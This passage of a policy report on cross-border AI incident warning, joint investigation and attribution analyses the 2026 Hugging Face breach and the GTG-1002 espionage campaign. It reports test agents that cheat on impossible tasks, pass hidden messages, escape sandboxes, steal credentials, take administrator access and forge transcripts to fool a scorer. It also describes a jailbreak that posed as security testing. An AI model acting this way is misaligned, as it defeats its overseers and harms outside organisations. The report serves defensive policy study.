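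| 4. Pattern | Does a recent incident share the same root cause? | If so, assess the incidents together |
| 5. Severity | Has any recognised type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it still spreading across borders? | Escalate if harm in two countries is confirmed, if containment needs action abroad, or if the spreading harm is irreversible; alert for other spread across borders |
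| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Would the averted harm have been severe, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? | If both, alert; otherwise discard |

The immediate triggers serve the same purpose as the four diseases that countries must always report. Gomez and colleagues did not include intent as a criterion, since people can rarely tell at first whether an incident was deliberate, and the health rules apply to natural and deliberate outbreaks alike. This is sensible because an official with compromised servers can send a warning without deciding whether the cause is a rival's attack or a system that nobody controls.

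The time limit for linking incidents under criterion 4 depends on what they have in common. It is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, and 60 days for similar uses or groups of users. It is 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate. A single company can reliably check only for technical causes. Checking for the other links would require a central body with data from many developers.

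In criterion 7, Gomez and colleagues define D as the share of the change from the earlier state that nobody can reverse, so D = 0 means full recovery and D = 1 means none. An assessor estimates D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring technical assets such as weights and data, and restoring the surrounding society. Each step depends on the one before, so if the developer cannot regain control, D is 1 for the later steps too, even if the system has stopped doing damage for now.

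An assessor may need hours to judge whether the process has stopped, but years to judge whether public trust will recover. She therefore starts with the highest value of D that the first reports allow and revises it later. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when damage may be permanent and its consequences are uncertain, it is valuable to keep the option to act differently once more is known. Dismissing an incident too soon gives up that option. But almost any unfamiliar incident looks irreversible in the worst case, and governments will start to ignore a system that escalates most such incidents.

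### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the procedure. Five led to escalation, two to alerts, and they discarded three.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, including children | Escalate |
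| Chatbot users in many countries showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| The Pravda network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database open with about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A programming agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
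| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The test shows that people can apply the criteria to real events, but not that their answers are right, because no independent list exists of incidents that deserved an international response. The team chose and judged the cases itself, and it acknowledges that others might judge them differently. The two Russian cases also overlap because they share a database entry.

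It is unclear why the Grok case escalated, because Gomez and colleagues give two explanations. In one passage, they say the case met the severity criterion once they added together the images, which users were making at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Elsewhere they say that no single type of harm reached level 4 and that the case escalated because it crossed borders. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, so the spread alone was enough for escalation. But if a case like this does not meet the severity criterion, an identical one confined to a single large country might not escalate.

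The military case raises a greater concern about conflict among rival AI systems. The published framework excludes no field, yet the team discarded this incident because it was military. They noted that it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten, and they suggest referring such cases to another body. If governments adopted the exclusion without that referral, their warning system would not cover clashes between armed AI systems, much as the nuclear convention leaves out weapons.

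The agent that attacked the software maintainer shows how much the response can depend on how literally officials read a question. Nobody had identified the model or its operator, so it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that they could shut the agent down. On a literal reading, that should have triggered immediate escalation, although an alert seems more reasonable for one unpleasant article about one person.

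The chatbot case raises a problem that a better form would not fix. Psychological harm among users of a global product is continuous, with no point at which it starts or ends, so the criterion on spread would always require escalation.

### An agent in Medicare's files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

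AI was clearly a causal factor, and the framework excludes no field. The only immediate trigger in question is loss of control. OpenAI arguably could not correct its agent until August, because it did not know what the agent was doing. But if the agent had finished its task and stopped, "loss of control" would be a strong term for what happened.

Criterion 4 requires assessors to search for related incidents. On 11 July, 23 days after the Medicare access, OpenAI agents began an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That gap is within the 30-day limit for incidents with a shared technical cause. If both incidents arose from the same model or the same fault in its controls, assessors should judge them together, and the combined case might well be severe enough to escalate.

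Taken alone, the Medicare access would probably stay below level 4 unless there were signs of serious or lasting damage. Opening the files may have harmed people's privacy, depending on whose information they contained. Harm was confirmed in at most one country, and nothing suggests that it was still spreading when OpenAI reported it. A loss of privacy is hard to reverse, but it would mainly affect Australians. The case could still meet the near-miss criterion, because an agent that can open one government's files without permission could probably do so elsewhere, and it could do severe damage if it altered or published them. On these facts, alerting other governments is the most defensible result.

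The delays are easy to calculate, except that "August" leaves a range of 31 days.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access (18 June) to OpenAI's discovery (1–31 August) | 44–74 days |
| From the discovery to the notice to Australia (10 September) | 10–40 days |
| Total | 84 days |

The health rules allow three days for assessment and notice together, and even the shortest possible delay after discovery was more than three times that long. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit if it made the discovery on 26 August or later, but it would have missed the European code's five-day limit whatever the date of discovery in August. These are only comparisons. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since opening files does not injure anyone, and the European rules were not written for Australia.

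More than half of the delay had passed before OpenAI knew anything. Even if it had told the Australian government immediately, the government would have learned 44 to 74 days late. A deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten this part of the delay, and a fast takeover could be over in that time. Companies would also need a duty to look for incidents, for example by checking within a set number of hours which outside systems their agents had entered.

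Under a rule modelled on the nuclear convention, the United States would have had to warn Australia in this case, because the activity belonged to a company under US jurisdiction and affected another country. Washington could have done so only if OpenAI had told it first. A direct call from the company to Australia is quicker than a message through two governments, but it does not reach other countries whose systems the same agent might have entered. A good rule would require both the direct call and the notice through governments.

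### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most to gain from such a rule, and they have taken a first step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both governments had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said it valued the American use of the term. The next exchange is due by November 2026.

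The difference in names may be harmless, but it could matter if the two sides also differ about what the channel is for. Officials thinking of superintelligence might reserve the channel for calls about a system that nobody can control, while those thinking of AI in general might expect a call about a leak of medical data.

A channel, like the older military hotlines, lets governments send a warning but does not by itself oblige them to send one. The nuclear convention specifies which accidents require notice, what a notice must contain and who must be reachable at night. It also lets the recipient use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. The two governments would need to settle the same points for AI and decide how quickly their own companies must report to them.

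Confidentiality will probably be the hardest issue to settle. In the espionage case from the ten incidents, Anthropic detected a campaign by a Chinese-linked group against several countries, and the framework called for escalation. An American official who reported it through the new channel would be sharing evidence with the government she suspected. She might reasonably warn the other victims first and contact Beijing later or not at all.

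## How can states establish together what is happening?

A government that receives a warning may not know what caused the problem. In the first hours, criminals, a rival state, a runaway AI agent and a faulty software update can all look alike to an official with compromised servers. But the government would send the police after criminals, confront a rival state, ask other countries to help shut down an AI agent, and leave a faulty update to a company's engineers.

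In joint diagnosis, several states use shared evidence to establish which kind of event is under way. The best-documented example so far involves two American companies rather than governments, and even they took a week to realise they were investigating the same incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access.

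Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended, and agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in the folder names of Artifactory, a store they were allowed to install software from. They also found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

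On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their passwords when they processed it. By the afternoon agents were running commands on those servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

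Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed an intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but could not identify the model or its operator. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with broken safeguards or an open model without any. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents came from a developer's own test.

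OpenAI did not know this either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems set off an alarm, but nothing seemed to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

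OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw earlier signs in late May, when agents used a message board and reached the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, so some engineers who dealt with the problem first encountered it as an outage.

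The same behaviour therefore looked like a fault to some people at OpenAI and like a crime to Hugging Face. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks it would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. In that case, a Chinese laboratory would have sent the question that OpenAI sent on 17 July, asking its American victim whether the laboratory's own data was safe. American officials would probably have thought the laboratory was lying, although it would have been telling the truth as far as it knew.

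### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI gave them a much larger set. To test the larger set's coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

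Wijk and colleagues could not question the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented experiments that might have explained its behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded from the investigation the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's safeguards and everything after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They write that, apart from the removals they flag in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

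In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record by tampering with the program that carries out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the tampering was aimed at ExploitGym's automatic scorer rather than human readers. But a more thorough forgery would have been harder to find, so the investigators could not rule one out.

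The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had carried out the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not catch the copies lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

The agents' motive remained open to interpretation. In July, both companies believed that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many of them were already sure that their tasks were impossible. Reaching this conclusion took more than five weeks after 20 July, although both companies were cooperating and had no reason to suspect each other of an attack. In an incident between states,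 a government's answer to a similar question about motive could decide whether it sees espionage or an accident.

### How states investigate air accidents

States already have rules for investigating an aircraft accident together when several of them hold part of the evidence. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains these rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where the aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and see all relevant documents.

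The lead country should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. Before publishing the final report, it shows the other countries a draft, and they have 60 days to comment. They can have any comments it does not adopt attached to the report. The sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and any inquiry into guilt must be separate.

These rules do not force a government to be honest. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. Iran then led the investigation into its own forces' act because the crash had happened on its territory. Experts in Paris did not read the flight recorders until about six months after the crash. Still, other countries had a recognised right to take part in the investigation, which they would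 not have had if the aircraft had been military.

For AI, the country where the harm occurs would be a poor choice to lead an investigation alone. Aircraft wreckage mostly lies in one place, but the evidence in the July attack was split between two companies. Hugging Face had its own logs and some it had recovered from an outside server the agents used, while OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning. A team led jointly by the victim's country and the developer's country would have a better chance of getting both sets of evidence, though it would need a rule for what to publish if the two leaders disagreed.

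### A procedure for joint diagnosis

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence. When a warning arrives, each side should freeze its logs, the agents' transcripts and a copy of the model, and store them where the suspected system cannot reach them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. Each side can also send the other a cryptographic fingerprint of every file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code does not reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone later alters the file. A government could therefore commit to a set of records before deciding whether to share them.

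The two sides then agree on a list of competing explanations and write down what they would expect to find if each were true. They should do this before either government has publicly accused anyone. The list should always include the possibility that a test got out of control, which Hugging Face did not include in its guesses in July. It should also leave room for an explanation that nobody has thought of.

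Next, named experts get access to the evidence. OpenAI reached its agreement with the outside investigators nine days after it had linked the attack to its agents. This would be far too slow in a fast takeover, so governments need to choose the experts, clear them for secret material and settle the terms of access in advance. They also need to prepare the experts' tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese developer, on its own computers. A joint team should have models from several developers ready, so that it does not have to rely on a model related to the system under suspicion.

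Finally, the team issues interim findings that give a probability for each explanation and state what evidence would change it. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed narrow early investigations, which could establish basic facts while a full investigation takes weeks or months. OpenAI's first statement on the attack described its findings as preliminary, and the company added dated updates a week later. Hugging Face also softened its claim that the agents had been after answer keys. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are a failure only if nobody announces them.

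Interim findings should also separate different kinds of evidence. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), a study of the attack based on published accounts, distinguishes the agents' own words, the investigators' summaries of what agents did, and Simon's interpretation of both. Rival governments could agree that an agent wrote a message while disagreeing about what it meant.

### When there are only minutes

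On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from an American submarine. One fear was that a single warhead might explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose officers activated his briefcase for authorising a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Svalbard. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to launching anything.

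Norway had announced the launch to Russia weeks earlier, but Russia's bureaucracy lost the message before it reached the radar crews. That notice was the most useful contribution Norway could make, because there was no time on the day for experts to travel or exchange files. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would look at data on missile launches together. It never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability.

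Governments could do something similar for AI by keeping a register of dangerous tests, with the dates, the servers involved and a person to call at any hour. With such a register, Hugging Face could have looked up the server name it found in its investigation. The register would not reveal secret tests, and an attacker might list a fake test as cover, but it would let two honest parties recognise an accident quickly.

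Russia also had an advantage that the victim of an AI incident might lack, because a missile has to fly towards its target and radar can track its course. Commands from an AI agent can look the same whether a general ordered them or nobody did, so the victim depends more on records held by others.

### A worked example

Suppose a government finds an intruder in its power companies' networks and traces it to a laboratory in a rival state. It must decide whether to send the rival its full logs and ask for help with a shutdown. There are four possible explanations:

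- State attack: a government ordered the intrusion.
- Crime: private individuals ordered it.
- AI outside its instructions: nobody ordered it, but an AI system is choosing the targets.
- Ordinary fault: nobody ordered it, and nothing is choosing targets.

The numbers in this example are invented. If the rival is attacking, sending it the logs reveals how much the government knows, which does 6 units of harm. If an AI is acting outside its instructions, withholding the logs lets it spread, which does 4 units of harm. If the cause is a crime or a fault, the choice makes no difference in this example. The government should share its logs if 4 × P(AI) is greater than 6 × P(state attack), that is, if the AI explanation is more than 1.5 times as probable as a state attack.

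The government updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. For each explanation, it multiplies the current probability by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Each cell in the table gives the likelihood of the evidence under that explanation, followed by the updated probability.

| Evidence | State attack | Crime | AI outside its instructions | Ordinary fault | AI ÷ state attack |
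|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Thousands of varied commands from constantly changing servers | 0.5 → 33% | 0.3 → 40% | 0.8 → 26% | 0.01 → 1% | 0.8 |
| No ransom demand after three days | 0.9 → 45% | 0.3 → 18% | 0.9 → 36% | 0.9 → 1% | 0.8 |
| Laboratory records show a test agent holding the stolen credentials | 0.05 → 9% | 0.01 → 1% | 0.6 → 90% | 0.01 → under 1% | 9.6 |

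After the first piece of evidence, for example, the four products are 10, 12, 8 and 0.3. They add up to 30.3, so the AI explanation has a probability of 8 ÷ 30.3, or 26%.

The missing ransom demand makes crime much less likely, but it doesn't affect the decision, because spies and runaway agents are equally unlikely to ask for money. The laboratory's records do affect it, because they raise the ratio from 0.8 to 9.6, well above the threshold of 1.5. To ask for them without revealing much, the government can send fingerprints of the stolen credentials and ask whether the laboratory finds a match. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered their connection in a similar way, although OpenAI was not trying to hide what it knew.

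The records come from the suspect, however, and the likelihood of 0.05 assumes that a guilty state could rarely produce convincing ones. That is reasonable if independent experts can inspect the original systems. If the laboratory only sends a copy, the victim might put the likelihood at 0.4. The AI explanation then has a probability of 54% and a state attack 45%, a ratio of 1.2, and the government should still withhold its logs. To raise the ratio from 0.8 to the required 1.5, the records must be at least 1.875 times as likely under the AI explanation as under a state attack, so the likelihood under a state attack can be at most 0.32. In this example, giving the experts access is more useful than collecting more of the evidence the victim can gather alone.

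The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. A state disguising an attack as a laboratory accident could produce all three together, and the calculated probability of an accident would then be far too high.

### Do all three scenarios need joint diagnosis?

States can take some protective steps before they know what kind of event they face, so the main argument for a shared diagnosis, that nobody can choose a response without one, is too strong. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its systems and replaced its credentials before it knew who had attacked it. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government can likewise disconnect its own networks while it is still uncertain. It needs a diagnosis before it takes actions that affect other countries,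 such as retaliating or asking for a shutdown abroad, because these can make matters much worse if it has misunderstood the event.

In a fast takeover, the AI system may falsify the evidence. The agents in July managed only small forgeries, but a more capable system might make its own actions look like a rival's attack. Comparing records from separate organisations helps, since the system would have to alter all of them consistently. But the July agents obtained administrator access at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, so comparison is not a complete defence, and each side also needs copies stored where neither network can reach them. Even a partial diagnosis would be valuable if it persuaded two governments that neither had attacked the other.

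In a conflict among rival AI systems, states have the greatest need for a shared diagnosis and the most reason to withhold evidence. A state that has attacked will not open its laboratories to its rival. An innocent state has a reason to open them, but its military may refuse because the same systems contain other secrets, so refusal is only weak evidence of guilt. Joint diagnosis will work best for accidents that both governments want to end. It can do little about a deliberate attack except give an innocent state a way to clear itself. States can settle legal responsibility after the danger has passed.

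The claim is weakest for gradual loss of control. If companies replace their staff over twenty years and each decision is legal, there is no intrusion to trace and no single moment at which to preserve evidence. States might still disagree about why wages or public influence were falling, and listing competing explanations with a probability for each would help. But that work would require statisticians and economists with years of data, and an emergency team of security experts could do little to help them.

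## Who is behind a harmful AI action?

When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the government will want to know which system did it, who was running that system, and whether another state is legally responsible. Each question needs different evidence. A developer may be able to prove that its model carried out the attack without knowing which customer was running it. Even if investigators identify the customer, they may not know whether that customer was working for a government.

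*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) divides attribution in a similar way for cyber weapons that act without human approval. Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted, operational attribution identifies who deployed it, and command attribution establishes whether a commander is answerable for it. NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017, shows that the first can be established without the last. American prosecutors connected it to Russian military intelligence through code and servers from earlier operations, but no public record shows who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine.

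### The evidence and how to fake it

| Question | Main evidence | Who holds it | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Logs of the model's inputs and outputs; the victim's own logs | The developer and the victim, or only the operator if the model runs on private computers | Tampering with logs |
| Who operated or released it? | Account and payment records, servers, agent identifiers, working hours | AI companies, cloud providers, security firms | Stolen accounts, rented servers, planted code |
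| Is a state responsible? | Orders, contracts, payments, intercepted messages | The suspected state and other states' intelligence services | Forged or withheld documents; work through intermediaries |

A developer's logs are the best evidence of which system acted, but the victim cannot see them. Hugging Face, for example, could not name its attacker until OpenAI came forward. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no developer has logs of the attack.

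Account records can point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator relying only on the account records would have blamed the company. Anthropic also no longer considers a skilled, sustained campaign a reliable sign of a well-funded state, as investigators once did. This is because it has seen a lone activist and ordinary criminals run campaigns that would until recently have taken many skilled people.

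Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained features copied from North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian intelligence officers with the attack. Even a genuine trace to a government's computers proves little, because somebody else may have taken them over. The Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to the international law of cyber operations, calls such a trace "usually insufficient evidence" against that state. Malik and colleagues cite this passage and would require several independent technical clues that all point to the same state.

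Intelligence services may have the only evidence of who gave the orders. A government may lose its source if it publishes an intercepted message, so it often publishes only its conclusion, or nothing. In August 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it had stopped attacks on its aviation, energy and education sectors, but it did not name a culprit. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) suggests that it named no one because accusing a state is legally difficult, and states have not agreed on what evidence an accusation needs.

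### When is a state responsible?

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. Two conditions must hold, as Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains: the conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state if it comes from

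- an organ of the state, such as its army or a ministry, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders (Articles 4 and 7),
- people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or
- anyone at all, if the state later adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11).

A state's control over a private group is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels, but not for the rebels' crimes. Responsibility for the crimes required "effective control" over the operations in which the rebels committed them, and even helping to plan operations and choose targets was not enough. In 1999 the tribunal for the former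 Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control", but the International Court of Justice kept the stricter test in 2007.

A state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The court also allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would have been. The same allowance would help the victim of a harmful AI action when the suspect holds all the logs.

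There is dispute over how far the duty applies to computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for "internationally wrongful acts" carried out with information technology. Read literally, the norm does not cover the acts of an AI system that nobody controls, because only states can commit internationally wrongful acts. The court's wording in the Albanian case more broadly covered acts contrary to the rights of other states.

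Some harmful acts, mainly espionage, can be legal between states. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) explains that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, although a particular operation may violate the victim's sovereignty. A government that proves a rival's spies stole its files may therefore still have a weak legal claim.

### An AI that exceeds its instructions

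If a military unit launches an AI agent that then does something nobody ordered, its state is still responsible. Malik and colleagues base this on the rule that a state is responsible for what its organs do, regardless of who or what carried out the action. A further rule strengthens the case by holding a state responsible even when its soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders, and the same should apply to its software. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it first blamed a technical malfunction, but it expressed regret and did not claim that someone else was responsible for the launch. An Indian Air Force inquiry later found that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

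Individual guilt is harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. An AI agent may do its damage in seconds, before the commander has any warning. Malik and colleagues also point out that an earlier court rejected the idea that knowing of a general risk is enough for liability. A state may therefore owe compensation for an attack even if no court could convict anyone for it.

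*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for what an autonomous cyber weapon does within its authorisation. The state could escape responsibility by showing that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that humans had enough control when they deployed it. The paper scores control from 0 to 1, according to how well the state can understand, predict, interrupt and audit the system and how much time it has to intervene. A hypothetical well-governed weapon scores 0.91, below the 0.98 required for attacking a purely civilian target such as a hospital. Nayak and colleagues chose the weights for these factors themselves and call them illustrative.

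Few states would qualify for this exemption, but it would still weaken the existing rules. Under those rules, a state is responsible when one of its organs exceeds its authority, no matter how carefully the state supervised it.

The existing rules work less well when a private group runs the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who argues that in ordinary liability law, an operator can avoid liability by not controlling its agent if liability depends on how much control it exercises. The effective control test creates the same incentive for governments. For example, a spy agency that gives a contractor a powerful agent faces less legal risk if it doesn't supervise how the contractor uses it.

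### One intrusion, three answers

Suppose an AI agent on servers in State A enters a water company's network in State B and stops the pumps for two days. Its instructions were only to map the network. State B sees the same commands from the same servers in each of these versions:

- Military: State A's cyber command launched the agent.
- Proxy: a private hacking group launched it. State A's intelligence service supplied the money and the agent, but the group chose the target and ran the operation.
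- Test: a company in State A was testing the agent, which got out. The government knew nothing about it.

| Version | State organ? | Instructions or effective control? | Duty over territory | Is State A responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Yes, although the agent exceeded its instructions | No need to ask | No need to ask | Yes, for stopping the pumps |
| Proxy | No | Probably not, since money and tools are not enough | Breached if State A knew of the attack and could have stopped it | Possibly for its support or its failure to act, but not for stopping the pumps |
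| Test | No | No | Begins when State A learns of the attack | Not unless it then fails to take reasonable steps |

The table assumes that State A would breach its obligations by stopping a city's water, which few lawyers would dispute. If the agent had only mapped the network, as instructed, its action might count as espionage and lead to no legal claim, even in the military version.

If State B obtained a message in which the intelligence service ordered the attack on the water company, the answer in the proxy version would probably change to match the one in the military version. In the test version, the most important evidence is when State A learned what was happening. State B should therefore warn State A immediately, because State A cannot claim ignorance after receiving the warning.

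The answer also limits how State B may respond. It may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be unlawful, to make a responsible state stop. If it is wrong about who is responsible, its countermeasures are unlawful. But a state facing a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest can plead necessity without showing that another state did anything wrong. The Korean case study mentions this plea for breaches of unclear origin. In a fast takeover, a government could plead necessity to justify blocking foreign servers before anyone had established whose agent was running on them.

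### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers, which it named GTG-1002, using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers got the model to do the work by presenting it as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and a handful of intrusions succeeded. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a weakness, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take.

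Anthropic had strong evidence of which system acted because it had its own model's logs. At peak, the hackers sent several requests per second, too fast for a person typing. But Anthropic could see only their use of Claude, so it could not tell whether they also used other companies' models. The human approvals make responsibility simpler to assign than it might seem for such an automated campaign, since the AI was largely doing what the operators wanted.

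Anthropic was much less open about who those operators were. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company's report did not explain how it had identified the group. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he could not disclose.

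The overlap with earlier operations is probably the strongest of these reasons, but outsiders cannot check it. Working hours are weak evidence, because anyone can choose when to work and several other places share China's time zone.

Outside experts mostly criticised the report for what it left out. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Someone trying to frame China would also want the activity to be seen, though no public evidence suggests that this is what happened. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation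 that catalogues hacking campaigns, describes the group as "likely China nexus".

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence". That is a fair description of the published report, even if Anthropic was right. "State-sponsored" is also not a legal category. The hackers could have been ministry employees, whose acts legally count as China's own, or contractors, in which case a court would look for evidence that China gave them instructions or had effective control over what they did. Anthropic has not published anything that shows which they were.

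Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows how a company can make such a claim easier to check. It describes a Russian-speaking group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments, says its attribution fits public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard, and includes indicators of compromise. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July. Other investigators can therefore test at least part of the claim, but the evidence does not show who gave the orders.

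### The test breaches of 2026

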